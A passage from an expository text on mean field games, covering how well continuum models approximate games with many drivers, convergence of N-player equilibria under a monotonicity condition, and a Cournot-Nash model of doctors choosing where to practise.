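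|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.155 | 0.003 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 0.702 | 0.049 | 0.0003 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.700 | 0.0049 | 0.000003 | 0.0039 |
| Continuum | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A driver with no information about the others can exploit only their own effect on congestion, which is of order 1/N. A driver who can see the others can also avoid whichever time is busier that morning, and these random differences are of order 1/√N. With a hundred drivers, the saving is about 6 per cent of the driver's cost. Navigation apps provide some of this information, so for a few hundred informed drivers the continuum model may be less accurate than the small error in the equilibrium probability suggests.

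The argument also applies to other games with many players if the disturbances are independent and if costs and movements respond smoothly to the distribution of players. When N players follow the equilibrium plan of the continuum game, their distribution stays within roughly 1/√N of the predicted one, and a single player's deviation shifts it by roughly 1/N. So no player can gain more than a constant multiple of 1/√N by deviating.

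Proving that exact equilibria converge is much harder when players observe each other, since one player's deviation can then provoke reactions from all the others. Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions proved convergence in 2019 for smooth costs that satisfy a monotonicity condition. The difference between a player's expected cost in the N-player game and in the mean field game, averaged over the players, is at most a constant times 1/N.

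Monotonicity means that when the crowd moves from one distribution to another, costs on balance rise where players arrive and fall where they leave. On a network, this is the inequality that made the user equilibrium unique, and the bus lines violate it. Monotonicity rules out multiple equilibria in the limit, which would leave the equilibria of the finite games with no single point to converge to.

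Carlier and Blanchet (2013), in *Cournot-Nash Equilibria and Optimal transport*, use the monotonicity condition in a static version of the theory. Doctors of different types choose where to practise. Each bears a commuting cost, a congestion cost that rises with the density of doctors nearby, and a cost of being far from other doctors. If the last two costs together are strictly monotone, all equilibria have the same distribution of doctors.

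The wish to be near colleagues works against this, as it does on the bus lines, but the equilibrium may still be unique. Some equilibria minimise the sum of the commuting cost, an integral of the congestion cost, as in Beckmann's formulation, and half the interaction cost. One can average two patterns of locations by putting half of the doctors in each pattern or by moving every doctor half of the way from one to the other. The sum may be convex under the second kind of averaging even if it is not under the first. On a line, with convex costs, it is convex under the second kind, and the equilibrium is unique. The equilibrium is not efficient, because the doctors ignore the costs they impose on each other. In Carlier and Blanchet's numerical example, the total cost is about 1.8 times the lowest possible.
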